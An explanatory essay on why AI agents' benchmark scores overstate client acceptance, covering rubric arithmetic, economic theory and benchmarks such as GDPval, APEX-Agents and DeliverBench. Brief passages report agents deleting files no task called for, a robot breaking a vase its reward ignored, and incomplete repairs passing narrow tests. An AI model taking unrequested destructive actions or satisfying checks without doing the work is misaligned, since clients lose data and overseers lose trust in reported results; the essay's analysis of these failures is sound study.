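# Why AI agents' benchmark success differs from work a client would accept

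## What a benchmark pass and a client's acceptance each measure

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or desktop software. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold. An evaluation of an agent measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Agents now attempt paid work, such as repairing software, building financial models, editing video and writing reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. An agent succeeds on one when its output meets the conditions that the benchmark's makers wrote down, whereas success in a market depends on the client accepting the work as finished. Agents do well on many benchmarks of professional work, but clients would still reject much of what agents deliver.

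People who forecast automation often extrapolate from benchmark scores, so they need to know how much paid work a given score corresponds to. Developers also use the scores to judge whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that flawed evaluations can misrepresent what a model can do.

A commissioned job starts with a brief, the client's written description of the work together with any files the client supplies. It ends with a deliverable, the files the worker hands over as finished work. Acceptance is the decision to take that deliverable as finished, made by a client, an employer or, in open-source software, a maintainer (someone who decides what code goes into a project). Benchmarks of professional work often copy this structure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, pairs requests,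 which usually include reference files, with deliverables from experienced professionals.

### One workbook, three ways of grading

Suppose the owner of a kitchenware shop asks an AI agent for a workbook of the shop's June sales. The owner provides half a page of instructions and two exports, one from the till and one from the web store. The workbook should contain the cleaned transactions, tables of sales by product category and by week, a chart, and a summary page with the month's total at the top. The agent returns a tidy file within minutes, but the formula for the total stops at row 900 of a transactions sheet that runs to row 1,040, so the total leaves out the last days of June.

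Test-based grading means running code that checks the output. For the workbook, a script could open the file, confirm that the sheets exist, count the transactions and recompute the category table. The workbook would pass with a perfect score unless the script's author had thought to check one particular cell, in which case it would fail.

Software benchmarks rely on automated tests more than other benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the tests work on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example. The agent gets a written report of a problem and the code as it stood before the repair, but it never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others already pass and should continue to pass. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. This grading is fast,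 cheap and repeatable, which matters a great deal to a developer comparing dozens of versions of a model. But tests measure some qualities badly. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI agents' abilities, gives documentation as an example, because it is hard to write a test for whether an explanation is good.

A rubric is a list of criteria. A person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, scores each criterion separately, and the scores are then combined. A rubric for the workbook might have ten items: the file opens without errors; every transaction from both exports is there; no sale appears twice; dates share one format; every product has a category; the category table matches the transactions; the weekly table matches them too; the chart has labelled axes; the summary fits on one printed page; and the total on it is right. The agent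 meets nine of the ten. If the items carry equal weight and the benchmark gives partial credit for the share of criteria met, the workbook scores 90%, even if the client would reject it.

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never processes the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Developers need that distinction to see progress. Partial credit is of little use to the shop owner, who ordered the workbook to get the total. A correct total is a critical criterion, which means the owner will reject the workbook if the total is wrong, however good the rest is.

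In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, bankers reviewed every rubric criterion with critical weight to make sure that work that failed it would be unacceptable to share with clients. Work that meets all of these criteria has none of the listed critical failures, but it may still be unfit to send.

Checking items separately can also miss contradictions between them. The shop's category table adds up to the correct figure for June, but the summary page shows a lower one. A grader who inspects each sheet alone may not notice the discrepancy. Similarly, an average over subtasks does not show whether the final files agree with one another. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional projects with several stages, scores the final package as well as the individual subtasks.

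Holistic judgement is one overall verdict on a deliverable, made without adding up criteria. The owner opens the workbook, sees a total well below what the shop banked in June, and sends the file back. The verdict depends on a quality threshold, the lowest overall quality the owner would accept, which the owner may be unable to write down in advance. That difficulty is worst in fields like design, where work can satisfy every listed item and still look amateurish. For this reason, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses holistic judgement instead of rubrics in its benchmark of freelance projects. Holistic judgement takes time, however, and another judge may not share the verdict.

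A client can still send back a file that passes a set of tests and scores 90% on a rubric, even if every grader did the job correctly.

### Tasks, standard and process

In the workbook example, benchmark scores and client acceptance differ only because they apply different standards. In real comparisons, the tasks and the process usually differ too.

A benchmark's tasks may differ from those in the market. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three benchmarks of paid work. One drew its tasks from past freelance jobs, while experts devised the tasks for the other two. One of those two, APEX-Agents, covers banking, consulting and legal work. Its makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this took them from ordinary work. All three benchmarks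 remove private data and separate their tasks from the policies and strategy of the wider business. Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval also leaves out work that involves extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

Some of these omissions follow from the rules of good test design. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task, and that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. This is fair to the agent, but it removes requirements that a client expects and the brief does not state. The shop owner probably has a few, such as subtracting refunds from the total and matching May's layout because the accountant pastes the figures into another file. A careful benchmark author would either add both to the brief or remove them from the rubric, which makes the score more reliable but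 the job easier than the one the shop would have ordered.

A benchmark's grader and a client may hold the same output to different standards. Researchers can study this in software by judging the same code twice. METR ran the original developers' tests on agents' code, then asked whether a project could merge the code into its codebase without substantial further work. The second judgment covers documentation, formatting, the agent's own tests and how easily others could maintain the code. When the two verdicts differ, neither the choice of tasks nor the conditions under which the agent worked can explain the difference.

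Those conditions are the chances a worker gets to ask questions and revise. A freelancer who took the shop's job could ask about refunds before starting and could send a draft. The owner would reply that June looks low, and the freelancer would find the short formula and correct it. The owner would end up with an acceptable workbook, though the first draft was no better than the agent's. A benchmarked agent usually works from a single written prompt and submits once. Some evaluators, including Mazeika and colleagues, tell agents not to ask questions. In a later comparison of tests with maintainers' decisions, METR noted that human developers can usually revise after feedback, while its agents could not. It concluded that a rejection doesn't prove the agent was unable to produce acceptable code.

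The comparison also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and budget that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. One more line in the prompt, telling the agent to recompute every total before it finishes, might have made the workbook acceptable. A benchmark with a fixed prompt would keep recording the failure even after a client with experience of agents had learned to add that line.

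A few recent benchmarks relax the usual set-up. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), agents can get facts from people in the customer's organisation, at a cost for each contact, and the score depends on whether the customer's business improved.

The effects of tasks, standard and process are hard to separate. Comparing an agent's score on a coding benchmark with its acceptance rate on freelance design projects changes all three at once. Judging the same output by both standards isolates the effect of the standard. Giving agents the same job with and without a piece of information shows how much that information affects the result. But hidden requirements belong partly to the task and partly to the process, since a freelancer could have discovered them by asking one question.

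### Who stands in for the client

"Client-accepted" nearly always means that a stand-in for the client accepted the work, or predicted that a client would. The original client has usually paid for the human version long ago and never sees the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues told trained evaluators to judge as a "reasonable client" would. *BankerToolBench* asked bankers how close each deliverable was to something they would send to their own superiors. METR recruited people who maintain the projects, but their decisions were hypothetical and no code went into use. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, simulates the user and adds veto checks, so an agent can satisfy the simulated user and still fail.

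One exception is Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested agents on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. It counts a partial score on its rubric as a failed task.

An evaluator standing in for the client has no money at stake and will never use the workbook. Brand and Burnham note that, for two of the benchmarks they reviewed, little is known about what helps graders think like a paying customer rather than judge by surface features, which is easy to do. An evaluator might admire the chart and never add up the column. Evaluators could also be stricter than a client. One trained to look for flaws would reject a file with a wrong formula, while a busy owner might correct the formula and keep the file, especially if it cost a few dollars.

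Reviewers also disagree about human work, so METR mixed in human-written code that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which was which. This gives a human baseline, the score that human work gets under the same grading. Without it, we can't tell how much of a rejection rate is due to the agent's work and how much is due to strict or inconsistent reviewers.

### When the grading rejects good work

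Benchmarks can also fail work that a client would accept. Suppose the agent had got the total right but named the summary sheet "Overview", and the test script looked for a sheet called "Summary". The workbook would fail the test even though the owner would never notice the difference.

Some benchmark tests reject correct work. OpenAI describes a task whose tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem correctly but gives the function another name will fail. In another task, the tests cover three faults but the description covers only one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a smaller case, in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test accepted only two spaces. The same benchmark can also have tests so limited that incomplete repairs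 pass, and readers can't tell from the overall score which kind of error is more common.

Fixed answers cause similar problems outside software tests. Anthropic describes a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the stored answer was 96.124991…. It also describes a model that failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the passenger. Whether that counts as good work depends on who the client is, since the airline might well have agreed with the failing grade.

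Comparing an agent's work with a professional's can be too strict a test of whether a client would accept it. One common measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI deliverable at least as good as the professional's. But clients often accept work that is somewhat worse than the best they could have had. If the professional's workbook was excellent and the agent's was only sound, an evaluator who applied the comparison literally would record a failure, even though the client would have accepted the agent's workbook.

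## Why a high average score can go with a rejected deliverable

The shop's workbook scored 90%, but the client still rejected it because the total was wrong. One such rejection can be bad luck. But for mostly arithmetic reasons, an agent can average more than 90% on a fair rubric over many jobs while clients reject most of its work.

### From a rubric score to an acceptance rate

Number the criteria in a rubric from 1 to n. Let xᵢ equal 1 if the deliverable meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be that criterion's weight. The rubric score is a weighted average:

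score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The client's rule has a different form:

accept if xᵢ = 1 for every critical criterion, and Q ≥ T

Here Q is the overall quality of the deliverable and T is the client's quality threshold.

Suppose a job has 20 critical criteria and an agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The agent's expected score is p, but its chance of meeting all 20 is p²⁰. If we ignore the quality threshold, an agent with p = 0.90 averages 90%, but the client accepts about 12% of its work. Acceptance rises to about 36% at p = 0.95 and about 67% at p = 0.98. An even chance of acceptance requires a p of about 0.966.

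| Chance of meeting each criterion | Meets all 5 of 5 | Meets all 20 of 20 | Meets at least 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 74% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 98% |

The quality threshold lowers these figures further. If one in five deliverables that meet every critical criterion still look too amateurish to use, 36% becomes 29%. An agent can therefore have a high average score without producing any acceptable work. In Epoch AI's November 2026 result, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work but met Epoch's standard on no task.

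The number of criteria matters as much as the agent's reliability. *APEX-Agents* (2026) lists only what a task needs to be complete, about four criteria per task. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long written policies, averages 12.7. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 81% of tasks with four criteria and 51% of tasks with thirteen. *HANDBOOK.md* also reports how often an agent passes when the grader forgives one failure, which separates near misses from attempts that failed several criteria. The last column of the table shows that forgiving one failure doubles the pass rate when the chance of meeting each criterion is 95%.

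Some benchmarks build into the score the client's rule that one serious failure is enough to reject the work. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, an agent scores zero on a task if it misses any mandatory criterion. If it meets them all, it scores 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for optional criteria. The stated reason is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) is less strict. Experts mark each report from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, and a zero on any of them rejects the whole report, but they give a zero only for faults as serious as fabricated data. *DeliverBench* gives its fatal criteria no weight in the score and checks them separately.

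*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, found average rubric scores from 29% for Qwen3.5 to 81% for Anthropic's Opus, and the best agents met most criteria even on tasks they failed. Grading errors also compound across criteria. One automated grading method tested in the paper gave an average of 0.83 where human graders gave 0.70. If passing a task required meeting eight independent criteria, each met at the average rate, the pass rate would be 23% under the automated grading and 6% under the human grading.

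### When errors come together

Real errors often share a cause. If the agent never opens the shop's web-store export, it gets the transaction list, both tables and the total wrong. The workbook then fails four criteria, but the client rejects only one deliverable. So for a given average score, more deliverables have no errors when the errors cluster.

Suppose half of an agent's jobs are easy for it, with a 99% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, and half are hard for it, with an 81% chance. Its average score is still 90%. If clients accept only work that meets all 20 criteria, they accept 82% of the easy jobs and about 1% of the hard ones. That makes 42% overall, compared with 12% if the chance were 90% for every criterion on every job. In the extreme case, every error falls in the same tenth of jobs, and the acceptance rate equals the average score.

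An average of 95% over 20 criteria could also mean that every deliverable has exactly one error, in which case the client accepts none of them. A 95% average is therefore compatible with any acceptance rate from 0 to 95%, and only the scores of individual deliverables can narrow that range.

For a given average score, unevenness between criteria lowers the acceptance rate, which is the opposite of the effect of unevenness between jobs. For example, an agent might have a 0.99 chance of meeting each of 19 criteria but a 0.30 chance of meeting the last, perhaps because it is bad at checking its own totals. Its average is about 96%, and clients accept 25% of its work. They would accept 40% if the same average were spread equally over the criteria. If the developer raises the weak skill to 0.90, the average rises by three points and acceptance rises from 25% to 74%.

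### Why acceptance can rise suddenly

When an agent improves steadily on each criterion, its acceptance rate rises slowly at first and then much faster. With 20 independent criteria, all of which must be met, raising the pass rate on each from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a third of a percentage point to the acceptance rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifteen points. An agent that started at 0.80 and gained one point a month on each criterion would take ten months to reach 12% acceptance and nine more to reach 82%.

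Small benchmarks don't show the early part of this curve. At an average score of 0.70, the acceptance rate is below one in a thousand, so a benchmark of 100 jobs would usually record no accepted work, even if the agent's score had risen from 0.50 since the last test.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that seemed absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Many of these reports came from tests that give credit only if every symbol of the answer is right, such as adding two four-digit numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on arithmetic. Under all-or-nothing accuracy, performance on longer answers improved abruptly with model size. When they counted wrong symbols in the same outputs, the improvement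 was smooth. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. Their formula assumes that each symbol is right or wrong independently of the others, which they admit is false, though it gives curves of the right shape.

Their explanation covers only some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, notes that researchers also find sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training. A jump in acceptance could therefore come from the all-or-nothing rule or from a new ability, and the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

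The analogy with clients also has a limit. The jump may disappear if a researcher chooses a smoother metric, but it is real for a client who can only use finished work, even if every underlying skill improved gradually.

### When trying the agent first pays

A client can do well out of an agent whose work it usually rejects, as long as attempts are cheap to make and check. Let the agent's attempt cost a, the review r and the human version h, and let q be the acceptance rate. Assume for now that a person redoes rejected work from scratch. Trying the agent first then costs, on average,

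a + r + (1 − q)h

Going straight to the human costs h. The agent is worth trying first when a + r + (1 − q)h < h, which rearranges to

q > (a + r)/h

If the agent's attempt costs $50, the review costs $70 and a human costs $600, trying the agent first breaks even when the client accepts 120/600, or 20%, of its deliverables. A client who rejected three out of four would still save an average of $30 a job. If a deliverable must meet 20 independent criteria, the agent needs a chance of about 0.92 of meeting each one to break even. At 0.90, trying the agent first costs about $647 on average, which is more than hiring the person from the start. At 0.95 the average is $505, and at 0.98 it is $319.

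Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for GDPval. On average, their experts needed 109 minutes to review a deliverable, at a cost of $86, and 404 minutes to do the task themselves, at $361. The models cost less than a dollar per task, so the acceptance rate needed to break even was about 24% and depended almost entirely on the cost of review. As the acceptance rate, they used the share of deliverables that experts rated better than the human's. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work about 11% more expensive, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, made it slightly cheaper and GPT-5, at 39.0%, cut the cost by about 15%.

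That is a strict measure of the models' work. When other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic.

A client can also ask the agent to try again before turning to a person. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, another attempt is worthwhile under the same condition as the first, and retrying until something passes costs (a + r)/q. At 36% acceptance and $120 an attempt, that is about $335. Under the GDPval assumptions, repeated attempts increased both GPT-5's advantage and GPT-4o's loss. But attempts are seldom independent. An agent that hasn't been told the shop subtracts refunds will probably leave them in every time. A professional who sees what went wrong can change the prompt, though, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, and that should improve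 the next attempt.

**Repairs.** Much rejected work needs fixing, not redoing. If it costs c on average to bring a rejected deliverable up to standard, the condition becomes

q > 1 − (h − a − r)/c

When the repair cost c is the full $600, the client must again accept 20% of first drafts for the agent to be worth trying. At $500 the required rate is 4%, and below $480 the agent is worth trying even if the client never accepts a first draft. The short formula in the shop's workbook, for example, would take a minute to correct. But some work takes a person longer to untangle than to redo from scratch, and at a repair cost of $700 the required rate rises to 31%.

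**Missed errors.** So far the reviewer has caught everything. Let u be the share of jobs on which the reviewer accepts a deliverable with a serious fault, and L the loss when that happens. The bar is then

q > (a + r + uL)/h

where q now includes the work accepted by mistake. A 2% chance of missing a $5,000 error adds $100 to the cost of every job and raises the bar from 20% to 37%. If a person doing the job would sometimes make the same mistake, only the extra risk counts. The GDPval sum leaves this term out, and Patwardhan and colleagues say so. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, meaning dangerous or harmful if someone used them, so for some occupations the omission could reverse the result.

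More careful review lowers u but raises r. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice by making both the chance of detecting an error and the cost of checking depend on how hard the worker looks. It also allows the worker and the institution to value success differently. For example, an employee who won't bear the $5,000 loss has less reason to spend another half hour on the formulas.

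The same reasoning applies to work with several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm that can hand the AI a chain of steps and check only the last output. The chance that the chain succeeds is the product of the chances for its steps, and the expected time is the time for one check divided by that product. In one example, the AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, so the whole chain works only about one time in four. Because a check takes only 4 units of time, handing over the whole chain is still the fastest option. It takes an expected 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 when each step is assigned separately to the AI or a person, whichever is faster.

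That result depends on quick and reliable checking. Demirer and colleagues assume that verifying a long chain takes no longer than verifying its last step, and that the AI tries again until the output is right. Comparing the shop's total with its bank deposits comes close to meeting these conditions. Checking a legal opinion usually doesn't, since the reviewer has to read the cases. Change can also be sudden in their model because, as the AI steadily improves, the firm keeps its existing arrangement until another becomes cheaper, then switches several steps at once.

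### Kremer's O-ring

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models how errors multiply across tasks. It is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product requires several tasks, and a firm's expected output is proportional to the workers' skills at those tasks, multiplied together. Halving skill in two tasks cuts output by 75%, however good the other workers are. The firm also can't replace one highly skilled worker with two less skilled ones.

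The multiplication applies directly to critical criteria, and so does Kremer's example of a waiter. Waiting on tables can be treated as one task with a skill of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the bill) with a skill of about 0.99 each, and the product is the same. But splitting one rubric criterion into three in this way raises the average score from 97% to 99%, even though the service hasn't changed. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of average scores between rubrics that different people wrote.

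But Kremer's model describes a product's value, while a client either accepts the work or rejects it. Kremer defines skill as the average share of the product's value that survives a worker's contribution, so a worker who ruins one item in twenty has the same skill as one who always takes 5% off the value. Over 20 tasks at a skill of 0.95, both kinds of worker leave an average of 36% of the full value. If the workers occasionally ruin items, the client gets a perfect product about a third of the time and otherwise nothing, but if they always take off 5%, the client gets a mediocre product every time and may never accept it. Kremer gives the example of slightly flawed garments that sell at half price, but work that a client sends back has no such partial value.

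A variant in the same paper fits better. Production runs in stages, each worker either succeeds or destroys the item, and others can spot a failure before putting in more work. For example, Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if his assistants' part was acceptable. A client can likewise check an agent's data before the agent builds the tables. Kremer also mentions jobs with a backup, such as a second pilot, which fall outside the basic model but may be important for agents. If a second agent found and fixed half of the first one's errors, the chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, and the chance of acceptance would rise from 36% to 60%. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors, though, which would make the gain smaller.

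Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and can do them better. If an agent builds the workbook, for example, someone is free to check the total. So when the tasks in a job depend on one another, adding up the ones that can be automated, as many indices of exposure to AI do, overstates how many workers AI will displace.

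### Paying only for what can be measured

Workers in Kremer's model make mistakes, but they have no reason to neglect one task in favour of another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how pay can give workers such a reason. Its best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that the teacher will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't cover.

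The proof uses the example of a builder renovating a home. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. Up to a fixed amount of effort, the builder enjoys the work or at least doesn't mind it, and on a flat fee will divide that effort as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on detail costs the builder some of that bonus. The builder then puts all the effort into speed and none into detail, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

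Benchmark scores can be compared to the bonus, and client satisfaction to the neglected detail. The comparison is closest for developers, who have limited staff, computing power and training data and who get publicity for high scores. It is weaker for the agent doing a particular job, which has no leisure to protect. It also depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that more attention to one activity makes it harder to give attention to the others. If the two activities help each other, then under their formula the measured one should get a larger reward. Training a model to pass software tests, for example, may also make it better at writing readable code, in which case rewarding the tests also helps the maintainers.

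The theory would explain rejected work well if unmeasured quality fell as scores rose. If both improve together and clients still reject the work, a simpler explanation is that small errors multiply, which doesn't require anyone to have neglected anything.

Two of the paper's other conclusions seem useful whichever is true. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that punctuality bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standard and buyers can specify and check its quality. By the same logic, benchmark scores should predict acceptance better in standardised work than in bespoke work. They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A client could give an agent the task of reconciling the two sales exports, which has a right answer, and leave the summary page to a person.

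### The brief as an incomplete contract

Both theories so far assume that somebody knows the requirements. Often the client hasn't written them down. Economists call an agreement complete if it specifies what should happen in every circumstance, and they have long held that almost no real contract is complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side means the promise to hold if the peas are rotten or a hurricane has destroyed the crop, even though it looks complete.

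They list several reasons for such gaps. People don't think of every case, writing the cases down takes time, and some qualities are hard to describe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later. All of these reasons apply to a brief, though the last is easy to overlook. A client who writes half a page may sensibly be expecting questions and a second draft.

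The acceptance formula can also include requirements missing from both the brief and the rubric. Suppose the agent has a 0.98 chance of meeting each of 20 listed criteria, and the client has five critical requirements that aren't listed. If the agent has a 0.80 chance of meeting each of those, the chance of acceptance falls from 67% to 22%, while the rubric score stays at 98%.

Human workers fill many gaps in their instructions without asking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a case from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person working on the same terms would walk round it. The person's written contract doesn't cover vases either, but law, custom and the risk of a bad reputation add implied terms. The right choice still depends on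 the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, unless the vase is sacred to the patients.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about agents with explicit reward functions, and the robot doesn't represent current agents well. A language model has learned from text about how people behave and what clients like, so it would very likely guess that the vase matters. It can also supply the general terms of a trade, such as labelling the axes of a chart. But it can't guess that this shop's accountant needs May's layout. A freelancer couldn't guess that either, but would learn it from the first complaint and remember it in July.

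## Rubric-graded benchmarks of professional work

Professionals judge a deliverable partly by standards that the brief doesn't state. To account for these standards, benchmark makers can have experts compare whole deliverables and pick the better one, without listing their reasons. They can also have experts write the standards down as a rubric, which a language model can then apply to thousands of deliverables. Many recent benchmarks of professional work use a rubric, but GDPval, which influenced most of them, began with expert comparison.

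### GDPval and its successor

Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and about five reviewers checked each task. One task is to draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and based its results on them.

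An expert in the occupation graded each task by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the launch results of October 2025, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. The experts could sometimes guess which files came from a model, because OpenAI's models favoured em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

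Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues added a paragraph of instructions telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. That is well past parity with the professionals on these tasks. But the experts judge only which of two files is better, not whether they would accept either, and a model's win over a weak human version shows little about the quality of its work. The tasks have also become dated. More than half depend on live web research, and about 5% ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that is now over, such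 as the energy market in the first half of 2025, so later models can look up what happened.

Expert grading is expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate it. The automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. This is close to the 71% agreement between the experts themselves, but that rate is low for people in the same occupation judging the same deliverables. OpenAI still recommends human grading.

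The most current scores come from GDPval-AA, a variant run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works on the 220 public tasks with the same scaffold, and AI judges compare the models' deliverables with one another. These comparisons produce Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In late November 2026, three models were tied for first within the margins of error of about 25 points: Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Under the usual Elo formula, Claude's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600, means winning about 82% of comparisons between the two.

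These ratings can't be converted into acceptance rates, because the comparison leaves out the professionals' deliverables. The same ratings could arise whether clients would accept nearly all of the top models' work or almost none of it. Ratings from different versions also can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis reset the scale in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1428.

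### APEX-Agents and the all-or-nothing rubric

*APEX-Agents* uses a more elaborate setting. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out a project over five to ten days, with one member playing the customer. They produced the emails, spreadsheets and slides that a real engagement would, with an average of 166 files for each of 33 projects. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files.

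Each task has one to ten critical criteria (4.06 on average), and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. An LLM judge decides whether each criterion is met, and it matched experts' labels in 98.5% of 747 cases. In January 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the criteria on average and passed 24.0% of the tasks. A month later, Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6.

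That pass rate is surprisingly high, because an agent that met each of four criteria independently 39.5% of the time would pass only about 2% of the tasks. Some tasks have only one criterion, which explains part of the difference, but errors very probably also cluster in the same tasks. The calculations above that treat criteria as independent are therefore too pessimistic for this kind of work.

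The benchmark's makers ran each agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of tasks at least once and 13.4% all eight times. On tasks it passed only some of the time, a client would need to know which attempts were right, and for many of these tasks, checking means redoing much of the work.

Most of the tasks are also less like commissioned work than their elaborate setting suggests. In 422 of the 480, the agent only has to send a message containing, for example, a price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The three best agents scored five to seven points lower when they had to create or edit a file. Since the criteria cover only the requested output, an agent could pass while doing damage elsewhere. Agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, though no task called for it. Such deletions are rare, but a client who lost a file would probably be unhappy with the work even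 if the answer was correct.

### DeliverBench: good parts, weaker package

A client wants a project's files to agree with one another, even though the instructions have often changed during the work. *DeliverBench*, published in November 2026, uses 11 real projects reconstructed with the help of 13 experts. The projects include a refinancing, an audit, a home redesign and the processing of drug-safety reports, and contain 150 subtasks in total. Almost two-thirds of the input files arrive after the agent has started, and simulated clients comment on its submissions. The agent builds on its own earlier files, so a wrong figure in the due diligence goes into the financial model unless the agent finds and corrects it.

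An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each subtask when the agent submits it. It then grades the final package on the quality of the individual files, their consistency with one another, and whether the package meets the project's requirements. A fatal failure reduces the project's final score to zero.

All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest final score, 65.0 out of 100, compared with an average of 79.8 on the subtasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.7 on the final package, and the weakest system scored 40.4. Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90 points on 75 of the 150 subtasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 54, and no other system did so on more than 40.

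Some of the failures closely resemble the one in the shop's workbook. In a financial due-diligence project, new feedback corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a change note but left the old figure in the schedule that fed the calculations. In the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its summary that nobody had verified that the records were complete, but its detailed workpaper still described them as complete. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that the home's owner no longer wanted a dressing table but kept the table in its list of current decisions.

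A grader who checked only whether the agent acknowledged the new information would have passed all three. In the audit project, all seven systems met the criteria for responding to the reviewer's comments. Four carried the changes through to the other affected files, and only one passed the related check that a reader could trace the changes across the package.

The detailed results suggest that something other than the extra consistency checks lowered the scores. The highest average for the quality of individual files in the final package was 65.7, compared with 73.0 for consistency and 74.3 for the package as a whole. Files may have become out of date as new material arrived, as in the cases above. Alternatively, the final grading reused only 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria, and those may have been harder to meet than the rest. The published comparison doesn't separate these explanations,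 so it's unclear how much of Claude Opus 5's 15-point drop reflects quality lost by working on a long project.

On average, the agents scored 75.8 for completeness and 54.4 for usability. They usually included what the client had asked for, but often in a form the client couldn't act on. A rubric made up mostly of items like "includes a risk table" would therefore overrate them.

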